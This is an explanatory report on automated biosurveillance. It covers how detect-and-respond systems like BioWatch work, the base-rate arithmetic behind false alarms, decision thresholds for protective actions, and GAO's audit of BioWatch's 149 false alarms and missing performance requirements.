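# Automated biosurveillance and biodefense: false alarms, human decisions and dual-use risk

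## How an automated detect-and-respond system works

Biosurveillance means gathering and interpreting data on disease in people, animals, plants or the environment to get early warning of an outbreak or a biological attack. Much of it is long-established and routine. Doctors report certain diagnoses, laboratories confirm them, and health departments watch the totals. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people in the United States, five of whom died, the US government wanted faster warning. In 2003 its new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up BioWatch, a network of air collectors in large cities that is supposed to give early warning if someone releases a dangerous pathogen into the air.

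A detect-and-respond system, such as BioWatch, runs from a sensor or data feed, through an alarm and its confirmation, to a protective action. People can do every step, and for a long time they did. There is now strong interest in having software do more of them. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reported that biosurveillance has become one of the top three concerns of DHS's research arm.

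DHS's *Biosurveillance and Biological Detection Capabilities* (2026), a request to industry, lists what officials would like software to do at each step of detection and response. GAO's *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, describes in detail what people do. The audit is eleven years old, but DHS's recent notices describe much the same daily routine. This account uses only public sources, which leave out some details because DHS requires local staff who may see sensitive BioWatch information to sign non-disclosure agreements.

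### Where the data come from

BioWatch still relies on people to collect its air samples. *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, a DHS notice offering local agencies money to run the collectors, describes a portable unit that draws air through a filter for 24 hours. Every day of the year, an operator replaces the filter and delivers the used one to a local laboratory. An automated version would be a "lab-in-a-box" that takes in air, tests it and sends the result over a network without anyone visiting it. DHS worked on one for about a decade and cancelled the purchase in 2014.

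Syndromic surveillance looks for unusual rises in symptoms and behaviour, such as emergency department visits, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. In the US, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP). According to CDC's *About NSSP*, hospitals remove identifying details from each visit record and send on the patient's main complaint, diagnosis codes and location. About 85% of US emergency departments contribute, often within 24 hours of a visit, and the system receives more than 10 million electronic messages a day. Software collects the data, but health officials still review the results and work out whether anything is wrong.

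Event-based surveillance searches news, social media and official reports for signs of outbreaks. The best-known tool is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which the World Health Organization (WHO) hosts in Berlin. More than 110 countries use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. WHO and its partners launched a new version in October 2025. The EIOS team says it adds AI, new data sources and a multilingual interface. The software processes more text than any team could, and public health staff choose which reports to follow up.

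Wastewater testing looks for pathogens that people shed into sewage, even if they never see a doctor. CDC publishes results for influenza A, COVID-19, measles and a few other diseases, updated every Friday. The national programme had about 1,300 sites in June 2026, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026), which argued that the programme needed sustained funding to continue past the autumn.

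Genetic sequencing reads the DNA or RNA in a sample. Laboratories can sequence a single microbe or, in metagenomic sequencing, everything in the sample at once, which produces far more data than a person could read. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that AI models can already identify known pathogens quickly from genomic data. Predicting what an unfamiliar organism would do to people is harder, and they expect it to depend on larger and better datasets.

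### From alarm to action

BioWatch tests for agents on a list. The laboratory uses PCR (polymerase chain reaction), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect, and runs one screening test for each agent. If a test is positive, staff run several more on other stretches of that agent's DNA. If those are also positive, the laboratory declares a BioWatch Actionable Result. Because the tests target listed agents, staff know which agent the alarm is for. Anomaly detection instead uses software that learns what is normal in a data stream and flags departures from it. Nobody has to know in advance what to look for, but the alarms are less specific. A jump in emergency visits for breathing trouble might come from a new virus, wildfire smoke or a change in how one hospital codes its patients.

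Somebody then has to confirm the alarm. In BioWatch, the second round of PCR helps do this, and the laboratory may also grow the organism to see whether it is alive and which antibiotics kill it. According to GAO, the time from a pathogen landing on a filter to a declared result includes up to 24 hours for sampling, up to 4 for collection and transport, and up to 8 in the laboratory. Sampling takes up two-thirds of the worst case, so a faster laboratory alone would not shorten it much.

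Confirmation can also come from a second data stream, as it did during the 2026 World Cup. CIDRAP News' *Ad hoc organization relies on creativity, 'scrappy' funding to monitor public health* describes how the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina noticed people on social media complaining of stomach trouble. Her team alerted wastewater analysts, who found a large spike of adenovirus. The team then handed the matter to the local and state health departments. People carried out every step, and DHS would like software to do more of this work. In its request, DHS includes "autonomous validation systems" and asks suppliers how they would reduce or eliminate dependence on central laboratories.

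Even a correct laboratory result may not indicate an attack, because some of the organisms on the BioWatch list live naturally in parts of the United States. None of the alarms up to 2014 turned out to be an attack. Each city therefore has an advisory committee of public health officials, first responders and others, which decides whether a confirmed alarm means the public is in danger. Members consider known threats, may ask for more laboratory work, and hold a local conference call, usually followed an hour or two later by a national one. Software could assemble the evidence for them, and DHS's list includes risk scores, dashboards and tools that combine signals from clinics, travel data and sensors.

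Action may mean changing a building's ventilation, diverting trains, evacuating an area or giving out medicine. Giving out medicine is the slowest of these because officials have to establish who was exposed, choose distribution sites, move the stockpile and record who received what. Software can help with the planning and the records, but staff still have to hand out the drugs.

When no suitable vaccine or drug exists, the system has to produce one. In early 2020, researchers published the structure of the coronavirus's spike protein, which vaccine designers rely on, about six weeks after the virus's genetic sequence was released. The National Academies judged that AI could now predict the structure of a similar protein in hours and could speed up the design of vaccines and antibodies. An automated countermeasure pipeline would connect such software to laboratory robots to produce candidate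 treatments for a detected pathogen with little human work. AI does not shorten testing, manufacturing and delivery in the same way. OpenAI, which sells such software, acknowledges this in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), writing that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, factories and clinics.

### Errors and their consequences

Sensitivity is the share of real events that a system detects. If a kitchen smoke alarm sounds in nine fires out of ten, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of non-events for which the system correctly stays silent. If the alarm stays silent on 980 out of 1,000 days without a fire, its specificity is 98%. The other 20 days, when burnt toast set it off, are false positives. A more sensitive setting will usually detect more fires but also produce more false positives.

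The action an alarm triggers matters as much as how often the alarm is wrong. Opening a window is a low-consequence action because it does little harm and anyone can close the window again. Emptying a block of flats at three in the morning and drenching it with sprinklers is a high-consequence action. In biodefense, a low-consequence action might be changing the ventilation, and a high-consequence one might be closing an airport or medicating a whole district.

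The phrase "false positive" can mislead. When toast sets off a smoke alarm, there is smoke but no fire. In the same way, a BioWatch laboratory can correctly detect an organism's DNA on a filter when there has been no release and nobody is in danger. GAO uses "false positive" only for cases where the agent is absent. From here on, this report uses the term more broadly, for any alarm when the threat it signals is absent, because an official deciding whether to evacuate a station needs that meaning.

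### Degrees of autonomy

Calling a whole system "automated" or "manual" hides most of what matters. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work of any such system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each. The scale that goes with the model has ten levels, but for biodefense four will do. Take a detector in a large building:

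- Software informs: it shows the reading to the duty engineer.
- Software recommends: it proposes closing the air intakes, and the engineer decides.
- Software acts unless stopped: it will close the intakes in five minutes if the engineer does not cancel.
- Software acts alone: it closes the intakes and reports afterwards, if at all.

A system that a person can veto can differ less than it seems from one that acts alone. A veto is only as useful as the person's chance of reaching a judgement in time. If a BioWatch committee needs an hour or two just to get onto a national call, a system that gave it ten minutes to object would in practice be acting alone.

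Real systems automate some of these stages much more than others. Hospital data reach CDC with almost no human effort, but the software that analyses them only provides information. In BioWatch, people go out to change the filters, a fixed rule determines when a result is declared, and a committee takes over from there. Most documented systems still end in a human decision. The 2026 DHS request follows this pattern. It covers autonomous monitoring and validation but specifies "human-in-the-loop alerting", meaning that a person stays involved when an alarm goes out, and its list does not include software that orders protective actions. OpenAI also wants experts to review its models' work, and writes that AI should strengthen existing surveillance institutions, "not displace them".

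If software does the collection, analysis and confirmation, the committee sees a finished conclusion instead of laboratory work by people it could telephone. *Designing automation for human use* (2010) proposes judging an automated system first by its effects on the people who operate it, including complacency and loss of skill, and then by its reliability and the risks that follow from its decisions. By those tests, automating the early steps can weaken the final decision even if people still make it.

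### The case for automating, and the worry

DHS hoped that an autonomous detector would cut the time to a result from as much as 36 hours to under 6, which might reduce casualties and the number of trains running into a contaminated station. When GAO auditors asked for evidence, officials called these benefits "common sense" and pointed to modelling by Sandia National Laboratories. GAO found that the size of the benefit depended on assumptions outside DHS's control. For a disease that takes more than a week to cause symptoms, Sandia's model showed similar outcomes whether detection took 4 hours or 36. Faster detection helps most when the response is also fast. Another modelling study, on anthrax, found that more people would die if an attack was detected in two days and medicine took ten days to hand out than if it was detected in five days and medicine took two.

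By DHS's estimates, automation would make each BioWatch test far cheaper but raise the programme's total cost, so saving on staff is a weaker argument for it than one might expect. DHS estimated that the programme cost about $85 million a year with one test of each collector a day, and that three tests a day would cost $205 million. A hypothetical autonomous system could run six to eight tests a day for $96 million, not counting the price of the machines. It would give closer to round-the-clock cover, but local staff would also have to review data round the clock, and DHS left their cost out of its estimate. Automation would prevent some handling errors, such as the improperly transferred filters of 2004, but could add other faults, such as system crashes.

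The newer argument, which DHS makes, is that methods that search for known agents will not be enough once people can engineer pathogens by computer. DHS is offering nearly $1 million in prizes for algorithms that could serve as a "digital brain" for continuous streams of sensor data, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026). The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that AI can sort surveillance data "faster and at lower cost than any prior method", citing two OpenAI product announcements for that claim. It also warns that the technology could help attackers as well as defenders. At the meeting Wilkinson covered, David Alexander, the senior science adviser of DHS's research arm, said that no single technology would solve the problem.

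Public health officials told GAO and earlier workshops that a false positive could close airports and shopping centres, give drugs with side effects to people who were never exposed, and waste the stockpile. They also feared for their credibility, since fewer people may listen to a health department after it has evacuated a city for nothing. They said they would need complete confidence in a system that delivers results without human interpretation. DHS officials added that hackers might plant false results in a networked system or shut it down. Local officials expected false positives to be a bigger problem with autonomous detectors than with current ones, because autonomous detectors would test the air more often and each test could produce a false positive.

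## Why most alarms for rare events are false

Local officials expected detectors that test the air more often to produce more false positives. The arithmetic supports this, even for very accurate detectors, because biological attacks have a very low base rate, which is how often the real event happens. A detector therefore has far more chances to raise a false alarm than a true one.

Developers usually concentrate on sensitivity and specificity, but an official who receives an alarm needs to know the system's positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) illustrates the difference with an imaginary cargo scanner that checks 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. The scanner finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. Although its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%,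 only 15% of the 590 flagged items contain explosives. Biological attacks are expected to be far rarer than one in a hundred, so a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would have an even lower positive predictive value.

### The calculation

Suppose that a share *p* of all tests coincides with a real event. Multiplying *p* by the sensitivity gives the share of tests that produce a real alarm. In the other tests there is nothing to find, and multiplying their share, 1 − *p*, by 1 − specificity gives the share that produce a false alarm. The positive predictive value is the real alarms divided by all alarms:

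positive predictive value = (*p* × sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

The numbers in this example are invented. A network has 600 detectors, and a laboratory tests each one once a day, which makes 219,000 tests a year. Specificity is 99.99%, so one test in 10,000 gives a false positive, or about 22 a year. A real event happens once a century, and the network has a 90% chance of detecting it, which gives an average of 0.009 real alarms a year. About 1 alarm in 2,400 is therefore real.

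The alarm is still strong evidence. Before it sounded, the chance that this test coincided with an attack was about 1 in 22 million. The alarm multiplied that chance by 9,000, but this only raised it to about 1 in 2,400. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even if the network never missed an event, only 1 in 2,200 alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, no more than about 1 test in 24 million could give a false positive.

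If the laboratory runs six equally accurate tests a day instead of one, the network produces about 131 false positives a year. The attacks are as rare as before, so at best 1 alarm in 13,000 is real. DHS wanted autonomous detectors that would have run six to eight tests a day. According to GAO, DHS initially required a false positive rate of 1 in 10 million but did not specify whether that meant per test or per period of time. In the invented network, a rate of 1 in 10 million per test would produce one false positive in 46 years with daily testing and one in 8 years with six tests a day. DHS officials told the auditors that nobody could confirm so low a rate by experiment. It would take about 30 million tests without a single false positive to be 95% confident of it.

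Kaplan, Patton and colleagues (2003) did a similar calculation in *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* for testing all 13.9 million blood donations that Americans make each year. They assumed one attack a year that infected 1,000 people, a rate they called unrealistically high. With 99.99% specificity, laboratories would report 1,390 false positives a year and 3.7 true ones. If attacks were rarer, there would be fewer true positives but just as many false ones. They chose their other assumptions to favour screening too, but still advised against it, partly because victims would probably fall ill before a donor tested positive.

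### What a second test adds

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. Cazares sent the 590 flagged items through another, more expensive scanner, which flagged 88 of the 90 dangerous items and 20 of the 500 harmless ones. The share of final alarms that were real rose from 15% to 81%, but two more threats were missed. Much of the improvement came from a higher base rate, because the first scanner had already removed most of the harmless items. About one in seven of the items reaching the second scanner was dangerous, compared with one in a hundred at the start.

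BioWatch laboratories use a similar arrangement. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *BioWatch PCR Assays* (2015), the screening test should miss as little as possible, and the confirmatory test should distinguish the listed organism from its harmless relatives.

Suppose that the invented network's confirmatory test is as accurate as its screening test and that their errors are independent. The confirmatory test is then no more likely to be wrong on a sample the screening test got wrong than on any other. It would wrongly confirm one in 10,000 of the 22 yearly false positives, or about one every 450 years. Sensitivity would fall from 90% to 81%, because a real event would have to test positive on both, but nearly four in five alarms would be real.

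*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* acknowledges that researchers often assume the errors of different tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers seldom report how the errors are related. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* accepts the assumption only for tests based on different biology, such as PCR and the examination of diseased tissue.

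If a harmless soil bacterium carries the DNA sequences that two PCR tests target, both tests on the same filter will give a false positive, and so will repeating them. Something like this seems to have happened in BioWatch. Scientists familiar with the system told the Los Angeles Times that harmless relatives of one listed bacterium appeared to have caused most of its 149 false alarms (*U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds*, 2015).

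Even a little shared error can make the calculation badly wrong. If such an organism causes 1% of the invented network's false positives and always triggers both tests, the share of confirmed alarms that are real drops from nearly four in five to about 1 in 28. If it causes 20 of the 22 false positives, the share is about 1 in 2,500, no better than with the screening test alone.

A different kind of evidence provides more useful confirmation. Dunbar, Pillai and colleagues (2018), in *Perspective on Improving Environmental Monitoring of Biothreats*, reported the views of 39 specialists, who wanted more evidence before more drastic responses. They thought a laboratory should confirm the result on the same sample and rule out close relatives of the organism and natural sources before alerting health officials to a possible attack. Before officials treat a whole population, the specialists also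 wanted positive results from other locations, proof that the organism was alive and a rough map of the affected area. Patients with the disease would be stronger evidence still, since harmless bacteria do not make people ill, but by then the warning would be late.

### When to act

A 1 in 2,400 chance can justify some actions and not others. Let *C* be the cost of acting when there is no threat, and *B* the loss that acting avoids when the threat is real. If the probability of a real event is *p*, acting brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The benefit is larger when

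*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Doctors know this rule as the treatment threshold, which Pauker and Kassirer devised in the 1970s for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, review it in a slightly different notation. Here it is with more invented figures, which put lives and money on one scale:

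| Action | Cost of acting wrongly (*C*) | Loss avoided by acting rightly (*B*) | Act if the chance of a real event exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a building's ventilation | $1,000 | $50 million | about 1 in 50,000 |
| Evacuate a station | $1 million | $100 million | about 1 in 100 |
| Medicate a district | $100 million | $1 billion | 1 in 11 |

A single alarm has a 1 in 2,400 chance of signaling a real event, which justifies only the ventilation change. The network would make 22 needless changes a year, costing $22,000, for an expected benefit of $450,000. Evacuating on every alarm would cost $22 million a year for an expected benefit of $0.9 million. After a confirmatory test with 1% shared errors, the chance of a real event rises to 1 in 28, which is high enough to justify evacuating but not giving drugs.

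This is the main argument for first automating the actions that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. Their thresholds are so low that one unconfirmed alarm is enough to justify them, so having a person check it first would add little except delay. If a false alarm changes a building's ventilation, an engineer can restore it in minutes. The National Research Council's *Sensor Systems for Biological Agent Attacks* (2005) described a graded response to an indoor release. The ventilation would change automatically, perhaps without anyone in the building noticing. Occupants would be warned to put on masks once there was more specific information, and evacuation would come last. The committee warned that people will remove or ignore the warning system if the response is too drastic for the rate of false alarms.

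### Where the rule is weak

Nobody knows the base rate of biological attacks. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011) evaluated the programme without estimating how likely an attack was, because that lay outside its scope. The rule can still work without a precise base rate. If the invented network faces one event a decade, 1 alarm in 240 is real, and if it faces one a millennium, 1 in 24,000. None of the decisions on a single alarm changes across that hundredfold range. A rough guess is good enough when the threshold is far from the probability, as it tends to be for very minor and very disruptive actions. For actions in between, such as closing a single station for an hour, the decision depends on the guess.

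The base rate also changes. Cazares suggested estimating it roughly from historical records and intelligence tips, which vary with time and place. If good intelligence raised the estimated risk a thousandfold for one week, nearly three in ten of that week's alarms in the invented network would be expected to be real, even with the same detectors. In a talk on national syndromic surveillance, Fricker criticised setting the same alarm threshold everywhere, which ignores how much the probability of attack differs between places.

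*B* and *C* are also hard to estimate, which Nixon and colleagues consider the main reason why few doctors use the threshold. They propose starting from the probability and asking how large *B* must be compared with *C* to justify acting, rather than fixing *B* and *C* and working out the probability needed. *B* must be at least (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times *C*. To justify treating a patient with a 20% chance of disease, failing to treat must be at least four times as bad as treating needlessly. To justify acting on a single alarm in the invented network, failing to act must be about 2,400 times as bad as acting needlessly. An advisory committee could probably debate that ratio sensibly without agreeing on the cost of an evacuation.

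A more serious difficulty is that each false alarm may reduce the benefit of responding to the next. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) points out that the classic rule assumes the value of each outcome stays the same whatever the probability, which may not be true of alarms. Suppose that every needless evacuation leads a tenth of the people who would have obeyed the next order to stay put. After 22 of them, only about a tenth of those who would originally have obeyed would still leave, so the benefit of evacuating in a real attack would fall by about 90%. In the table, the threshold for evacuation would rise from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 11. The rule therefore has to be applied to a policy for all alarms, because judging each alarm separately leaves out its effect on later responses.

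Some evidence suggests that people stop responding to frequent alarms. Fricker quoted a description of health monitors who had learned to ignore their systems because there was "nearly an alarm every day". Cazares recalled a US warship off Bahrain in 1987, on which someone had switched off an audible alarm because the beeping bothered him. The operator was looking away when the system flashed a warning of an Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors. Both cases involve staff exposed to repeated alarms, so they are weaker evidence of how a city would behave after one mistaken evacuation. Health officials still fear that people will stop responding, and some told the 2011 committee that they would probably wait for patients to appear before handing out drugs.

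The rule compares acting now with never acting, but officials can usually also wait for another test, which matters when the action is irreversible. If the test is cheap and reliable, acting at once is better only when *p* exceeds *C* ÷ (*L* + *C*), where *L* is the extra loss that waiting causes if the event is real. This is the same formula with *L* in place of *B*, and the threshold is higher because *L* is normally smaller. If waiting half a day before medicating the district would cost $200 million in a real attack, officials should act at once only if the chance of an attack is above one in three. At one in five, medicating at once is better than doing nothing, but waiting half a day is better than either.

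Mass medication will harm some people, and Dunbar and colleagues note that a few may die of it. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, because people who have inhaled a pathogen may be treated too late. *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks*, a decision model of an anthrax attack, estimated that detecting the attack on the eighth day instead of the ninth would save several billion dollars. It weighed that saving against the cost and side effects of antibiotics after a false alarm. When a one-day delay costs so much, officials should accept weaker evidence before they act.

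### Sensitivity, false alarms and time

With syndromic surveillance, waiting is often the only way to get better evidence. *Syndromic Surveillance* (Stoto, 2005) describes a three-way trade-off for early-warning systems between sensitivity, false positives and timeliness. Health departments can usually cut false alarms only by missing more outbreaks, detecting them later, or both. Analysing a week's data instead of a day's makes it easier to tell a real rise from chance, but can delay the warning by up to a week.

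Stoto points out that if each of the roughly 3,000 US counties ran one system that gave a false alarm only once in a thousand days, the country would have three false alarms a day. Each system might watch ten or more data streams, such as different hospitals, symptoms and pharmacy sales. With ten streams, each with that same error rate, there would be about thirty false alarms a day.

Each alarm creates work for the people who follow it up. If a hospital expects 50 patients with flu-like illness and sees 55, nobody can tell which five are the excess, so staff have to investigate all 55. Many departments wait a day or two to see whether the rise continues, which is sensible but loses some of the time that the system was supposed to save.

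Designers can make this trade-off less severe by deciding in advance what to look for. Fever with a rash is rare and suggests early smallpox, so an alarm for that combination would be more reliable than one for flu symptoms, but it would be useful only for smallpox. Pooling data from all of a city's hospitals helps when cases are spread among them but hides a cluster at a single hospital. Stoto concluded that there was "no free lunch" unless designers had some idea of what to expect. He also doubted that the software would save much time, since an outbreak big enough to trigger it might soon be obvious to doctors anyway.

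The benefit of detecting an outbreak a day earlier depends on the disease. In Stoto's comparison, an attack with a non-contagious agent has already exposed everyone it will expose by the time anyone detects it, so early warning helps only if officials can quickly find and treat those people. With a contagious agent, 24 initial cases might cause 72 more about ten days later, and even a response on the tenth day could prevent some of them.

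### How to evaluate a warning system

In 2004, CDC published a method for measuring these trade-offs, *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues. The method has evaluators describe the system, measure how well it detects outbreaks, record the experience of using it and make recommendations.

One way to measure timeliness is to track ten milestones from exposure to the start of a public health intervention. People fall ill, buy medicine or see a doctor, and leave a record. The record travels to the health department, software analyses it and raises an alert, and staff then decide whether to investigate and what to do. Timing each interval shows where the delay is. Automation can shorten the middle steps, but it can't shorten the incubation period and does little to speed up the decision at the end.

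Buehler and colleagues write that as long as terrorism is extremely unlikely, the positive predictive value for detecting it "will remain near zero". They expect health departments to justify biosurveillance systems partly by other benefits, such as finding natural outbreaks, which are far more common. Lowering the alarm threshold raises sensitivity but makes a larger share of alarms false. A new type of data or a better algorithm can raise sensitivity without increasing that share, or reduce the share without lowering sensitivity.

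The framework also covers what a system's silence means, since governments sometimes value these systems for reassurance. Negative predictive value measures the share of silences that are correct, but it is a poor guide when events are very rare. If attacks came once a century, a detector that was switched off would be right on more than 99.99% of days. The framework's other condition is more useful. Before officials take comfort from silence, the system should have shown that it can detect outbreaks of the kind and size they want to rule out.

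Evaluators should record the number of alarms, the staff time each one took and the action that followed. They should also record how people discovered each known outbreak, including those the system missed. Under the framework, evaluators also consider whether false alarms caused needless anxiety, whether they wore out a department so that it ignored a real event, and whether investigating them did any good, such as improving communication. These records would let officials estimate *C* from experience.

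*B* is harder, because there are too few deliberate attacks to learn from. Buehler and colleagues suggest using natural outbreaks as stand-ins, including seasonal flu, norovirus and food poisoning, or adding simulated outbreaks to historical data. A system that misses a large norovirus outbreak is unlikely to be much use in an attack. But norovirus is easier to detect than an attack, because it returns every year and the software can learn from past seasons.

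## Audits of the BioWatch air-monitoring network

BioWatch has run for more than twenty years, and its long public record can be used to compare calculations about rare events with the performance of a real network. Most of that record comes from GAO's 2015 audit. Over almost two years, auditors read test reports and modelling studies and interviewed officials at DHS and the national laboratories. Members of Congress had asked for the audit after the Los Angeles Times reported in 2012 on the network's many false alarms and on doubts about whether it would detect a real attack.

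### A network set up in 80 days

President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in his State of the Union address in 2003. Within 80 days DHS had collectors running in 20 metropolitan areas by adapting equipment that other air-monitoring programmes already used. In 2005 it extended the network to more than 30 areas. By 2015 there were about 600 collectors, and the programme cost nearly $87 million a year.

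BioWatch collects and screens air samples daily and runs a set of verification tests after a positive screen, so a confirmed result comes 12 to 36 hours after a collector captures the organism. According to GAO, the National Academies concluded in 2011 that the program's hurried launch had left too little time to test the technology and check that it worked. At the time of the launch, DHS was a new department under pressure to field useful equipment even if it was immature.

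### The 149 alarms

From 2003 to the end of 2014, laboratories declared 149 BioWatch Actionable Results. Officials linked none of them to an attack or to any threat to public health. GAO published the yearly counts, shown here beside the changes that DHS made to the tests:

| Year | Alarms | Changes to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 8 | |
| 2004 | 19 | |
| 2005 | 4 | |
| 2006 | 9 | |
| 2007 | 31 | |
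| 2008 | 16 | DHS stops testing for one organism |
| 2009 | 20 | |
| 2010 | 23 | |
| 2011 | 14 | Stricter rule for calling a test positive; new screening tests begin |
| 2012 | 5 | New screening tests complete; verification tests added to rule out harmless relatives |
| 2013 | 0 | |
| 2014 | 0 | |

All 149 came from the tests for two organisms. Most came from the tests for one bacterium, and scientists traced these to a harmless relative that lives naturally in the environment. Experts told the auditors that before BioWatch nobody had had a reason to find out how common such relatives were, so DHS began testing city air without this information.

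The tests were still very accurate by ordinary standards. If 600 collectors had run every day for all twelve years, laboratories would have tested about 2.6 million filters and raised one alarm for every 18,000. The network was smaller at first, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher, but specificity was about 99.99%, the figure assumed for the invented network in the previous section. Even so, the network raised about one alarm a month, and all of them were false.

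DHS made three changes between August 2011 and December 2012 to reduce that number. The first was a stricter rule for a positive result. PCR copies DNA in repeated rounds, and after many rounds it sometimes copies DNA that does not belong to the target. Stopping earlier avoids some of those errors, but it also makes the test more likely to miss an organism that is there.

The second change replaced the screening tests. Laboratories had previously used tests developed by CDC for both screening and verification. The new screening tests came from the Department of Defense and targeted different stretches of DNA, so an organism that caused a false positive in screening should be less likely to cause another in verification. The third change added verification tests designed to distinguish the disease-causing bacterium from its harmless relatives.

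An earlier change probably helped too. In 2008 the programme stopped testing for one of the two organisms behind the alarms because CDC had moved it to a lower threat category.

There were no alarms between the last of these changes and the end of 2014. GAO called this "consistent with the possibility" that the tests had become more specific, but its auditors had not independently analysed the cause. The yearly number of alarms had also varied widely before, from 4 in 2005 to 31 in 2007, and no one had explained why.

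Chance alone is a poor explanation for two years without an alarm. The quietest year before the changes had four alarms. If alarms arrived independently at even that rate, the probability of two consecutive years without one would be about 1 in 3,000. Something had almost certainly changed, but the counts aren't enough to determine which of the adjustments mattered, or whether the harmless bacteria had become scarcer in the air. Two years is also a short trial. Even at 600 tests a day, two years without an alarm is compatible with a long-run average of about three alarms every two years.

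The more important uncertainty is whether the tests became less sensitive as they became more specific. Alarms would also have fallen if the network had become worse at detecting real organisms, so alarm counts alone can't show whether this happened. The National Academies also warned that false alarms have no permanent solution, because microbes evolve and new relatives of the target organisms keep appearing. They recommended that DHS keep checking its tests against an updated collection of those relatives.

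### Whether they were false positives

DHS officials used to object to the term "false positive", which CDC officials and others used for the BioWatch alarms. According to the Los Angeles Times, DHS officials had argued in public that the system had detected real biological material, even when it was harmless. Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, told the newspaper that health and safety authorities needed assurance that the system was "not crying wolf", and that DHS could not credibly give that assurance.

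The DHS argument holds when a laboratory correctly identifies a listed organism that lives naturally in the area. But most of the 149 alarms came from a relative of the listed organism. In those cases the laboratory detected real DNA but attributed it to the wrong bacterium, which is a false positive even in GAO's narrow sense.

Better tests can stop laboratories from confusing two species, but even a perfect test would be positive when the dangerous species itself lives in the local soil. In that case, officials need to know how much of it normally turns up in the area so that they can recognise an unusual amount.

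DHS did not use the term again in its formal reply to the audit, writing instead that BioWatch had "achieved proven operational success in the detection of airborne biological organisms". The audit mentions no detections in routine operation other than the 149 alarms, so this claim seems to rest on them. The alarms show that collectors in real cities can capture bacteria, that the DNA survives the journey to the laboratory and that PCR can find it, but not how large a release must be for the network to detect it, or how often it would do so.

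### Test results with no standard to meet

GAO's main criticism concerned attacks that the network might miss. DHS officials told the auditors that BioWatch could detect a catastrophic attack, defined as one large enough to make 10,000 people ill. To support that claim, DHS would have had to decide how reliably the whole network should detect such an attack, then calculate how sensitive each collector and laboratory must be to achieve that reliability. These targets are called performance requirements. Under DHS's own guidance, programmes should have them, but officials said they had not developed any for BioWatch in the 12 years since its launch.

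DHS had commissioned four main sets of tests. One tested the whole chain, from air collector to laboratory result, in a sealed chamber with killed microbes. The other three examined parts of the chain: the air collector, the steps that recover DNA from the filter, and the PCR tests. Each produced measurements, but without performance requirements nobody could say whether they were good enough.

DHS officials said that computer models filled this gap, but the auditors examined the modelling and disagreed. One group of studies, led by Sandia National Laboratories, compared hypothetical networks to see, for example, whether a few very sensitive detectors would do better than many less sensitive ones. These comparisons are useful for planning, but the researchers drew no conclusions about the network that DHS actually had. Other models, which DHS used to choose sites, relied on a 2004 test of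 an earlier version of the equipment. No study combined the best test results with a model of the real network and accounted for the uncertainties in the result.

DHS and GAO also disagreed about how to score the network. DHS preferred a measure called the fraction of population protected, which is based on many simulated attacks and gives more weight to detecting those that infect more people. GAO wanted to use the probability of detecting an attack that causes more than 10,000 casualties, because that matches the network's stated goal.

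The two scores can differ widely. Suppose that a model simulates ten attacks, one infecting 180,000 people and the other nine infecting 20,000 each. A network that detects only the largest attack scores 50% on a measure weighted by infections, because that attack accounts for half of all the people infected. Its probability of detecting an attack above 10,000 casualties is only 10%. DHS has a reasonable case for giving more weight to the worst attacks, since BioWatch exists to protect public health, and Sandia officials told GAO that the weighted measure suits some purposes. But it does not show whether the network meets DHS's goal. When the auditors asked how particular scores translated into types and sizes of attack, officials declined to explain.

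The models also depended on estimates of how infectious each organism is, some of them very uncertain. For one organism, the best data come from experiments on non-human primates. If an organism is more infectious than estimated, a smaller release, which is harder to detect, can make 10,000 people ill. The model would then overstate the network's ability to meet its goal, or understate it if the organism is less infectious than estimated. DHS supplied a single estimate for each organism instead of a range, so the results did not reflect this uncertainty.

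### Why the system is hard to test

Nobody can release a live pathogen in a city to test BioWatch, so it cannot be tested as directly as most detectors. A fire officer can hold smoke under a smoke alarm, and an airport can send a dummy weapon through its scanners. In 2015 the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground had no chamber that was both large enough for a BioWatch collector and its test equipment and secure enough for live agents, although it was building one.

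Testers therefore use substitutes, each of which makes the results less certain. Killed microbes may behave differently from live ones. A test chamber does not reproduce a city's weather or pollution. Parts that work well separately may work less well together, because some of the sample can be lost between steps.

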